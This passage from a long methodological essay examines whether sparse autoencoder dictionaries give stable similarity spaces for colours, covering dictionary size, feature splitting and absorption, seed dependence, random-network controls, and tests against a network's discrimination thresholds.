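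To test for completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If reconstruction improves, the latent is novel, because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent and swap it with its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so as a rule of thumb they classed a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE.

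Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657, or 43 per cent, had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smallest SAE had cos
ine similarities to it of only about 0.3. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower figure for the same research, saying that about a third of latents are novel when the dictionary doubles in size. The share may differ between pairs of sizes. Both figures are far higher than retraining alone would explain, since 94 per cent of latents had counterparts when the two SAEs were the same size.

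Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent. A novel latent also makes two inputs more similar if both activate it, and less similar if only one does.

Swapping the reconstruction latents usually reduced the number of active latents, because the larger SAE represented similar information more sparsely. Some of its latents each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents.

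Leask and colleagues illustrate such combinations with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination. In the small dictionary, a blue square shares one of its two latents with a blue circle, so their cosine is 0.5, and shares neither with a red circle, so their cosine is 0. In the larger dictionary, both cosines are 0. The larger dictionary therefore mixes colour and shape, which people perceive as separable dimensions.

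### Latents made of latents

To find out how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. This meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them, on average, to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in the original dictionary. Some of the decompositions were:

- Albert Einstein: scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E
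- Rugby: sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R
- Android: mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities

To check the decompositions, they gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent from five. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. But its meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing their directions with those of the ordinary latents made reconstruction only slightly worse. Many of the large dictionary's latents thus seem to be built partly from the small dictionary's.

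A meta-SAE could restore some of the similarity between scarlet and crimson. If it split each shade's latent into a red part and a distinctive part, comparing the parts would give a similarity of 0.8 again. The similarity would be 1 if the meta-SAE had only a red meta-latent, and 0 if it had a separate meta-latent for each shade. The result therefore still depends on a dictionary size that the analyst has to choose.

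Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, and that analysts should try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they do not claim that canonical units don't exist. An analyst who wants to detect spam can choose the size that detects it best. But if an analyst testing for a colour space chooses the dictionary that gives the expected one, the test is circular.

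### Why sparse training splits hierarchies

The calculation for scarlet showed that splitting lowers the loss in one example. Dorrell derives a more general condition on dictionaries that are optimal under the older sparsity penalty. His example is one latent for dogs and another for labradors. Since every labrador is a dog, the labrador latent is never active when the dog latent is off.

In an optimal dictionary, each latent must satisfy a condition on the inputs where it is off. For each of those inputs, we score every other latent by subtracting its mean from its value and dividing by the distance between its mean and its minimum, so a latent that is off scores −1. This gives one list of scores per input. We also take the cosine between the given latent's decoder direction and each of the others, and reverse the signs. The resulting list must be a weighted average of the lists of scores.

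When the dog latent is off, the labrador latent always scores −1, so every weighted average is −1. The reversed cosine must therefore be −1, which makes the cosine 1. The two latents can coexist only if they point in the same direction, which would make them the same latent.

Splitting avoids the problem by replacing the "dog" latent with separate latents for labradors, poodles and so on, which are never active together. Absorption avoids it by narrowing "dog" to "dog other than a labrador". Dorrell therefore regards absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

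By the same reasoning, the only dictionary in the table that reproduced the raw similarities can't be optimal under this penalty, because its scarlet latent is active only when its red latent is. The penalty pushes an SAE large enough to distinguish the shades to lose the relation between them.

Splitting also has no natural stopping point. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing at that input would reconstruct it equally well with a lower sparsity penalty. In a wide enough dictionary, one optimal solution has a latent for every input. Inputs on the same ray from the decoder's bias can share one, so dim and bright versions of a colour might share a latent. The latent activations for any two inputs on different rays would have a cosine similarity of 0.

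The theory has some support from a real SAE. Dorrell tested about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 activations and found no violations of the condition in the kind of text used for training. Violations did appear in French and German Wikipedia and in computer code. Colour patches might also be unlike an SAE's training data, so an analyst should not assume that the same relations between latents hold for them.

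But a trained SAE may not reach the optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial activations made from 256 features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features occurred only when a parent feature did. No SAE recovered all the features, and none had a latent that merged two of them in the way the theory predicts. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the median feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent, and the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Training for longer, or with the usual small batches, made little difference.

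These artificial inputs were hard to decode. The average number of features active at once reached about eight, roughly the square root of the number of dimensions, which is close to the limit at which simple decoders can recover every combination. Plascencia also used the plainest type of SAE, without the usual remedies for latents that stop firing. The result therefore casts little doubt on the absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured in language models. But it does show that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well and still get the similarities wrong, and that the theory describes what training pushes a dictionary toward, not what every dictionary will contain.

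### Latents that persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a network has one true set of features. They assume that every activation is a sparse combination of atomic features and show that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones. It also predicts that a general latent that disappears by splitting into more specific ones can return once the dictionary is large enough to hold them all.

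The tests covered two models that turn text into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the features recovered with 4,096 latents had matches at all five larger sizes. For three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, the two largest dictionaries recovered both general and specific features best. Some general features became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier again as it grew further.

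The apparent contradiction with Dorrell arises because the two theories assume different training objectives. Dorrell's penalty grows with total activation, so representing scarlet with both a red latent and a scarlet latent increases it. In Peng and colleagues' theory, each input can use up to a fixed number of latents, and the objective measures only reconstruction. Using both latents therefore adds no penalty as long as the input stays within the limit. If the limit is too low, combining features becomes worthwhile again, which may be why Peng and colleagues stress that the analyst must choose the sparsity well.

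The theories also make different predictions about large dictionaries. As the dictionary grows, the cosine between scarlet and crimson should fall towards 0 if Dorrell's pressure dominates, but settle near 0.8 if Peng and colleagues are right and the atomic features are red and each colour's distinctive part. The match rate of 70 per cent doesn't show which prediction is correct, because a latent can persist while similarities change. For example, if a small dictionary represents both colours with only a red latent, their cosine is 1. If a larger dictionary keeps that latent and adds one for each colour's distinctive part, the cosine falls to 0.8.

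### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective to protect general latents. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. They used five nested sets of latents, starting with the first 2,048 and then the first 6,144. Each set had to reconstruct every activation on its own, and the objective added together the errors from all five.

Suppose the red latent is among the first 2,048 and the scarlet latent is not. If the red latent did not fire on scarlet, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct scarlet badly, and the scarlet latent could not make up for it. The red latent therefore has to fire on scarlet too, and in the larger dictionaries the scarlet latent can add what is missing.

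The Matryoshka SAE did much better than a standard SAE of the same size on the first-letter tests that Chanin and colleagues devised. With an average of 40 active latents, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the standard SAE needed three. It was also better at isolating single concepts, and most of its scores stayed the same or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other SAEs often got worse.

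The Matryoshka SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 per cent for the standard SAE, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. The two-point difference is small on average, but it could matter for barely distinguishable shades, since both SAEs leave more than a quarter of the variance unexplained.

Nesting also does not guarantee the right distances. If scarlet and crimson are the only reds and are equally common, the general latent will probably learn their average, which includes a little of what is distinctive about each. Each later latent then adds some of one shade's distinctive direction and subtracts some of the other's. The codes for the two shades are (1.06, 0.35, 0) and (1.06, 0, 0.35), which have a cosine of 0.9. With ten equally common reds, the average is closer to pure red, and the cosine between any two shades is 0.82. Both values are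 far better than 0, but the cosine still depends on which colours were in the training data.

### Whether size is a matter of resolution

One attractive way to apply the pragmatic view that Leask and colleagues recommend to quality spaces is to treat small and large dictionaries as maps at different scales, like those of a country and a city, with neither more correct than the other. A Matryoshka SAE would contain several such maps.

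Just noticeable differences (JNDs) seem to rule this out, because they set a limit on how finely a perceiver can discriminate, and that limit does not depend on the analyst's tools. A JND does depend on the viewing conditions and on how often the viewer must tell the stimuli apart, but once the experimenter has fixed these, the viewer's performance determines the JND. If a viewer can tell scarlet from crimson, a space that puts them at the same point omits a difference between two of her qualities.

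Such a space could still be a useful summary if it kept the larger distances in proportion. In the earlier example, orange was 20 JNDs from both red and yellow, which were 40 apart. If we count in units of five JNDs, these distances become 4, 4 and 8, so we lose some detail but the shape stays the same, with orange still halfway between red and yellow.

Changing the dictionary's size can change the shape of the quality space as well as its resolution. Scarlet is much closer to crimson than to blue if the dictionary has one latent for all reds, but equally far from both if it has one for each shade. To test for this, we can group the inputs that the smaller dictionary treats as identical, then average the larger dictionary's similarities within and between those groups. If size only affects resolution, the averages between groups should be in the same order as in the smaller dictionary, and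 inputs should be more similar within a group than between groups.

Building distances from short steps makes the space less sensitive to dictionary size. In the earlier ring of 24 hue latents, orange was 6 steps of 5 degrees from red. If 5 degrees is the network's JND, orange is also 6 steps from red in a ring of 48 latents, because hues one step apart still have different codes and share at least one latent. With 72 latents the chain of steps can break, because two hues 5 degrees apart may each have a latent to themselves. The JND therefore limits how finely the latents can divide the ring before their overlaps stop showing which hues are neighbours, though it doesn't determine a unique dictionary size.

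Broad latents can also belong in the space, since Rosenthal allows for imprecise qualities. A general red latent might suit an input that the network can identify only as some shade of red, but it would be too coarse on its own for an input that the network can tell apart from neighbouring inputs. Which case applies should depend on what the network can discriminate. All of this assumes that a researcher can measure the network's just-noticeable differences without relying on the dictionary, since otherwise the researcher's choice of dictionary size would determine how fine-grained the space is.

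### Sweeping the sizes

Since no size is privileged in advance, an analyst should compare several and see which similarities survive:

1. Choose the inputs before training any SAE. They should include barely distinguishable shades as well as very different colours, all in the same context.
2. Train SAEs on the same activations, doubling the size each time. The sweep should continue past the point where a general latent disappears, because Peng and colleagues found that some return.
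3. Keep the average number of active latents about the same. Then repeat the sweep with more and fewer active latents, since absorption depends on sparsity as well as size. Train several SAEs at each size to separate the effect of size from differences between training runs.
4. Record the reconstruction error for the chosen inputs, and compare it with the raw distances between neighbouring shades.
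5. Compute the full similarity table at each size, always with the same measure. As a control, repeat this using the decoder's Gram matrix. Those similarities stay close to the raw ones when reconstruction is good, so a change that appears only in the plain comparison probably comes from how the dictionary divides the activations.
6. For each set of three inputs, record whether the first is more like the second than like the third. Report how often the answer is yes, no or a tie.

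Ties should be counted separately from reversals because they are weaker evidence. A dictionary that places scarlet equally far from crimson and blue misses scarlet's greater similarity to crimson, while one that places scarlet closer to blue contradicts it.

Applying the last step to the four dictionaries in the table shows that scarlet is more like crimson than like blue in two of them and equally like both in the other two. No dictionary reverses the relation, and the raw activations agree with it, so the analyst could report it as fairly stable. Crimson is more like ruby than like scarlet only in the dictionary with absorption. She should attribute that result to the dictionary unless the network also distinguishes crimson from scarlet more easily than from ruby.

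## Retraining the dictionary to see what is arbitrary

An analyst chooses a dictionary's size deliberately, but training an SAE also depends on a random seed, the number used to generate the SAE's initial weights. There is usually no reason to prefer one seed to another. If changing only the seed changes the similarity between two colours, the change can't come from the network under study, which is the same in both runs.

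### One network, many seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features an SAE learns depend on its random seed. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for every SAE and varied only the initial weights.

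Latents have no natural order, so they can't be matched across SAEs by position. Paulo and Belrose instead paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in each still had no counterpart in the other eight.

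Agreement between seeds fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was 30 per cent for SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, though these differed from the others in model as well as size. Absorption is probably not the main cause of disagreement, because it gets worse when fewer latents are active, whereas agreement improves. ReLU SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. The 94 per cent agreement that Leask and colleagues found came from small SAEs of the ReLU type.

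Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The table compares four types of SAE with 16,384 latents each. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

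| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the unstable share for TopK, which levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for matching similar qualities. Scarlet and crimson had a cosine of 0.8 in the earlier example, so a scarlet latent in one SAE would count as a match for a crimson latent in another. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked for such mismatches by comparing when matched latents fire. For SAEs trained on Pythia 70M with k at 64 or 128, the median correlation between the activations of matched latents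 was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for a latent and its second-best match. Most matches are therefore probably genuine, although the median could miss mismatches among a few closely related shades.

The share of latents that match can also make a similarity table look less reliable than it is, because latents that almost never fire count as much as those that fire constantly. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, unstable latents fired on an average of 0.18 per cent of tokens and stable ones on 0.44 per cent. These figures imply that about 3 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are unstable, about 38 are stable, and the rest are in between. Switching off unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than switching off stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely they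 fire. Unstable latents could still matter for barely distinguishable inputs, whose codes may differ in only a few entries.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that latents will reappear. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's after 5 million tokens, but only 2 per cent of latents matched closely. After 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

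### Harmless and harmful differences

*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve physics equations, found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched latents from different seeds. It interprets the dictionaries as different but equally valid decompositions. They may reconstruct activations equally well, but inputs that are similar under one dictionary can still be dissimilar under another.

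Two SAEs whose dictionaries differ only in the order of their latents give the same similarities. Reordering the latents reorders the entries of every code in the same way, so the cosines, Euclidean distances and city-block distances between codes don't change. According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, the only exact symmetries of an SAE are reordering its latents and rescaling them by positive numbers. Rescaling can change similarities, but fixing every decoder direction at length 1 rules it out.

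Dividing the inputs up differently is another matter. Suppose a network sees a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, and represents each by adding a colour direction to a shape direction. The four directions have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE with four latents could use one for each colour and one for each shape, or one for each combination:

| Stimulus | Red, blue, square, circle | One latent per combination |
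|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1.41, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1.41, 0, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1.41, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1.41) |

Both dictionaries rebuild all four activations exactly. In the first, the codes for stimuli that share a colour or a shape have a cosine of 0.5 and are 1.41 apart, and the codes for stimuli that share neither have a cosine of 0 and are 2 apart. The four codes form a square, with colour along one side and shape along the other. In the second dictionary, every pair of codes has a cosine of 0 and a distance of 2, so the codes are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. You can't tell from these distances that the stimuli vary in two ways, by colour and by shape.

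In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, the dictionary with combined latents was larger. Here both dictionaries have four latents, because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, so they are the same size and differ only in sparsity. The second dictionary uses one latent per stimulus instead of two, and its values add up to 1.41 instead of 2. The older penalty is therefore lower for the second dictionary, which loses the dimensions. With ten colours and ten shapes, the separate dictionary would need 20 latents and the combined one 100, so an SAE with only 20 latents couldn't give each combination its own.

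TopK with k = 1 also requires the combined dictionary. With k = 2, both dictionaries stay within the limit of two active features and have no reconstruction error, so they score equally on the training objective, and the initial weights may determine which one is learned.

This suggests one reason why TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU ones, and why they depend on it more as k increases. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise suggest that tighter sparsity reduces the seed's influence. But in the example, the penalty would make training produce the dictionary with the wrong similarities from every seed. Agreement between seeds shows that a similarity doesn't depend on the initial weights, but the training objective could still distort it every time.

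### When there is only one solution

Sparse coding theory gives conditions that guarantee a unique solution. Suppose first that we know the dictionary and that every set of 2k decoder directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Then each activation has at most one code with k or fewer active latents. If two different codes of this kind produced the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and the decoder would map it to zero, which linear independence rules out.

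An SAE has to learn the dictionary too, so it needs stronger conditions. Most of the theorems Dorrell surveys assume that a particular process generates the data, then specify when a learner can recover the true features. A typical theorem requires the activations to be exact combinations of a few features and the inputs to include enough different mixtures of them. The features are then unique apart from their order and scale.

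The four stimuli fail because they don't vary enough. Suppose we let the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, still with four latents and at most two active. The red squares now spread over the plane that contains the red and square directions, and the other three combinations each spread over their own plane. Each plane needs two latents to cover it, so four latents can cover all four planes only if each latent lies where two planes meet. The planes meet along the red, blue, square and circle directions. The combined dictionary no longer works, since its latent for red squares can rebuild only those whose colour and shape are equally strong.

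Real activations may violate these conditions in several ways:

- Nobody knows how many features there are or how many are active at once. With latents to spare, an SAE can add combined latents to the separate ones.
- Too many may be active. Lim and colleagues' SAEs had 512 dimensions to work with, so at k = 256 the theory would need every set of 512 directions to be independent, which is the most that such a space allows. Only 3 per cent of latents were stable, compared with 64 per cent at k = 64. The theory may not be the whole explanation, because nearly four fifths of the latents at k = 256 rarely or never fired.
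- Several features may lie in one small subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations in 32 dimensions from 80 ordinary features and another 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. Any three directions in a plane are dependent. The SAEs nearly always recovered the 80 ordinary features, but latents for the other 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run.
- Training may not find the best solution even if it is unique. Paulo and Belrose blame the many local optima in the SAE objective. Dorrell shows that an equivalent version of the problem has no inferior local optima if the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N inputs. That is 10 latents for four stimuli but about 500 billion for a million.

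Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of the same data converge on the same latents as the data grow. But they assume, among other things, that the best solution is unique and that training finds it, so the theorem doesn't establish whether retraining is safe for a given network.

### Different axes in the same plane

Colour might fail these conditions because hues form a ring. Even if one small group of SAE latents captures the ring, in Bhalla and colleagues' sense of "capture", many other groups can span the same subspace.

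Suppose one SAE represents hue with the earlier code of four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, and a second SAE uses the same code turned by 45 degrees. Both rebuild every hue exactly, and if the hues are evenly spread, their codes are equally sparse on average. But they disagree about which hues are similar:

| Pair of hues | Raw cosine | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 90 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
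| 45 and 135 degrees | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first pair is more alike in one SAE and the second pair in the other, although the network treats the two pairs the same. If we compare the reconstructed parts of the activations within the group, as in the earlier grouped distance, both SAEs give a cosine of 0, the same as the raw activations.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of something similar in GPT-2. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but a subspace fitted to the unstable latents of one SAE described those of another almost as well. *From Plato to Aristotle* likewise predicts that the seed will matter less for subspaces than for single directions.

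However, the subspaces are large. Gerasimov and colleagues measured their effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions uses, and found that it was 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions for unstable latents and about 80 per cent for stable ones. Retrained dictionaries could still differ substantially within subspaces that large, and it isn't clear how much of the instability comes from small groups like the one for hue. They don't claim that every unstable latent has this explanation.

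### Random networks

Latents that depend on the seed often make sense, so checking whether a dictionary's latents make sense is not a reliable way to identify the right dictionary. Paulo and Belrose describe a seed-dependent latent that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given only this description could predict with 86.5 per cent accuracy which examples activated the latent, yet the cosine similarity between the latent and its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

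Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, went further and removed what the network had learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In one copy, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept only the trained embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. A third was the model before training.

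They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the latents fired. The scores for the randomised copies were often close to those for the trained models, especially when the models were larger. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a repeated token had a different input each time. The descriptions then did little better than chance.

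One possible explanation is that the text itself has sparse structure. If the inputs to a layer are sparse mixtures Az, multiplying them by a random matrix W gives (WA)z, a mixture of the same features with new directions. An SAE could recover these features even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in toy models. They also found evidence that random networks make their inputs look sparser, but didn't settle which effect matters more.

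In later layers, latents from the trained models fired on a wider variety of tokens, while those from the randomised copies mostly fired on one or a few. The researchers don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. But a good description shows only that a latent tracks something in the input, not that the network learned to represent it.

Stability across seeds separates trained from random networks better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, although descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Even so, a stable latent may have nothing to do with what the network can discriminate.

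Another control randomises the SAE instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with ones whose decoder or encoder keeps its random starting weights. The partly random SAEs were modestly worse at preserving the model's predictions. A version whose decoder could move only slightly from its starting point did about as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better. If dictionaries this close to random directions can preserve the model's predictions so well, that test does little to determine which dictionary is right.

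*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such findings to a brain-imaging experiment. Researchers showed a dead salmon in a scanner pictures of people in social situations, and the standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives.

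The similarities in a quality space may come from the stimuli rather than from training. Two physically similar reds will often produce similar activations even in an untrained image network, since random projections tend to preserve distances. To check for this, the researcher should build both the raw and the sparse similarity tables for a randomised copy of the network. If the copy matches human colour judgements as well as the trained network does, the trained network's match is no evidence that training gave it a colour space.

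### Making dictionaries agree

Several researchers have tried to make SAEs less dependent on the seed. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for vision models, tie the dictionary's directions to archetypes derived from the data. This should reduce the influence of the initial weights, but it makes the choice of archetypes matter more. For instance, if every direction had to be an average of the four coloured shapes, none could be pure red, because every red stimulus also has a shape.

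Other researchers have trained two SAEs together and pushed them to agree. This may produce a better dictionary, but the SAEs' agreement is then no longer independent evidence about the network. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the weights and measures consistency by the absolute value of the cosine, so a latent for one hue could match a latent that points in exactly the opposite direction.

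Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. But this training made some latents less like those from other runs, which suggests that unstable directions can still help with reconstruction.

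A single run may also be enough to predict which latents are stable. Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours in the dictionary reappeared more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. If we pick one stable and one unstable latent at random, the stable one has the closer neighbours about 82 per cent of the time. A predictor that combined neighbour closeness with five other statistics worked almost as well on a larger Pythia model as one fitted to that model, and somewhat less well on GPT-2. The link between close neighbours and stability is mildly encouraging for quality spaces, since latents for similar shades would probably be close together too.

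Lan and colleagues (2024), cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the spaces spanned by SAE latents are also similar across different language models, even though individual latents vary with the seed. If that holds for colours, the table of similarities could be more reproducible than the dictionary.

### Comparing whole tables

We can test this directly by computing a similarity table for each seed and correlating the tables. Matching latents can't replace this test. In the hue example, each of the four latents in one SAE has a cosine of 0.71 with a latent in the other, so all four count as reappearing under Gerasimov and colleagues' rule. But the two SAEs' tables of plain cosines between the codes for eight evenly spaced hues correlate at only 0.66.

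A researcher could choose her colours in advance and train perhaps ten SAEs with the same settings and different seeds. If she used existing SAEs instead, she would need to check their seeds, because Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection, that all its SAEs started from the same one. She should also repeat the test with the training data in a different order. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order fixed, which Lim and colleagues think makes latents easier to match.

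She would then compute the same kind of table for each SAE and correlate every pair of tables. She should do this separately for neighbouring shades and for distant colours, because the easy contrast between the two groups could by itself produce a high overall correlation. A correlation is undefined if either table is constant, as with the combined dictionary, where all the cosines between different stimuli are 0, so she should also report how much the similarities in each table vary. Tables built with the decoder's Gram matrix can serve as a control, as they did when she varied the dictionary's size.

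Averaging the tables can remove some of the disagreement. If each seed turned the four hue latents by a random angle, the average cosine would depend only on how far apart two hues are: 0.76 at 45 degrees, 0.32 at 90, 0.05 at 135 and 0 at 180. This would restore the order of the ring. But averaging can't help with the coloured shapes if every seed finds the combined dictionary.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison for different SAE seeds on the same trained network, though a study may well exist because the literature is growing quickly. In the closest result, Liu and colleagues found better agreement between networks with SAE latents, but this doesn't show how much one network's table would change if someone retrained its SAE.

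## Testing both spaces against the network's own discriminations

A table of similarities can stay the same under every change of seed and dictionary size and still describe relations that the network never uses. If discrimination determines qualities, as Rosenthal holds, the better space is the one whose distances predict which inputs the network can tell apart.

To test this, the researcher needs a measure of discrimination that doesn't come from either space, so it has to come from the network's outputs. *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) instead treats the distance between two images' activation vectors as a measure of how well the network discriminates them, then compares this with human reaction times. Using that measure here would decide the question in favour of raw activations in advance.

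### Measuring what the network can tell apart

The researcher starts with several base colours and shifts each in different directions, such as towards yellow or towards white, in steps that range from barely different to obvious. The two stimuli in each pair differ only in colour. She then gives the network a forced choice, such as which of two patches is redder.

*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) shows how to turn such choices into a JND. An image model had to pick which of two charts had the stronger correlation. The study simulated 100 participants, each with 400 new pairs of charts at every base level. It then fitted a Weibull curve, which rises from guessing to perfect performance as the difference between the charts grows. The JND is the difference at which the curve reaches 75 per cent correct. New charts are necessary because a network with no internal randomness always gives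 the same answer to the same pair. With colours, the researcher could vary the patches' position or background from one pair to the next.

A forced choice also tests whether the network can follow the question, so a network that scores at chance may still be able to tell the inputs apart. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) asked language models to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama 3 8B Instruct was right 75 per cent of the time when one number was 5 per cent larger than the other, and 89 per cent when it was three times as large. The same model without instruction tuning scored 50 per cent, which is chance, although the distances between its activations for numbers were just as orderly. Mistral 7B scored 50 per cent even on ordinary digits, because it favoured one answer position.

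Rosenthal accepts any sign that a perceiver registers a difference, including priming, in which one stimulus affects the response to a later one. For a network, a researcher could swap one colour for another in the same context and measure how much the output probabilities change, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. But almost any change to the input alters some probability slightly, so without a threshold the network would seem to discriminate between nearly all pairs of inputs.

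*Blindfold learning of an accurate neural metric* (2017), which used recordings from neurons, suggests a way to set a discrimination threshold. It defines discriminability as the probability that two responses to the same stimulus are closer together than responses to two different stimuli, so 0.5 is chance. For a network, the repeated responses could be its outputs for one colour against several backgrounds. The study also used a smaller stimulus difference after an easy pair and a larger one after a hard pair, which concentrates the testing near the just-noticeable difference.

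### Predicting held-out pairs

The researcher next computes the raw distance and the sparse-code distance for every pair. For each space, she uses some of the base colours to fit a curve from distance to the share of correct choices, then tests the curve on the other base colours. The simplest Weibull curve has one adjustable number, t:

share correct = 1 − ½ × 2^(−d/t)

The network is at chance when the distance d is 0, and 75 per cent correct when d equals t. The table shows four held-out pairs, with distances in units of t. All the numbers are invented.

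| Pair | Raw distance | Prediction | Code distance | Prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two oranges | 1 | 75% | 1 | 75% | 76% |
| Scarlet and crimson | 1 | 75% | 3 | 94% | 78% |
| Two greens | 2 | 88% | 0 | 50% | 85% |
| Teal and slate | 1 | 75% | 2 | 88% | 90% |

Predictions from raw distances are wrong by an average of 5.5 percentage points and those from code distances by 13.5, so raw distances predict better overall. Code distances exaggerate the difference between scarlet and crimson, which have separate latents, and miss the difference between the greens, which share one. They predict better than raw distances for teal and slate. If a real test produced many pairs like teal and slate, the researcher would want to know how later layers separated them.

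Both spaces should have the same number of adjustable parameters. If every direction had its own weight, the test would measure what information each space contains rather than how well its distances predict the network's discriminations. The researcher should also fit a curve that predicts discrimination from the physical difference between stimuli alone, because distances in both spaces will usually grow with that difference. The most useful pairs of stimuli differ physically by the same amount but vary in how easily the network discriminates them.

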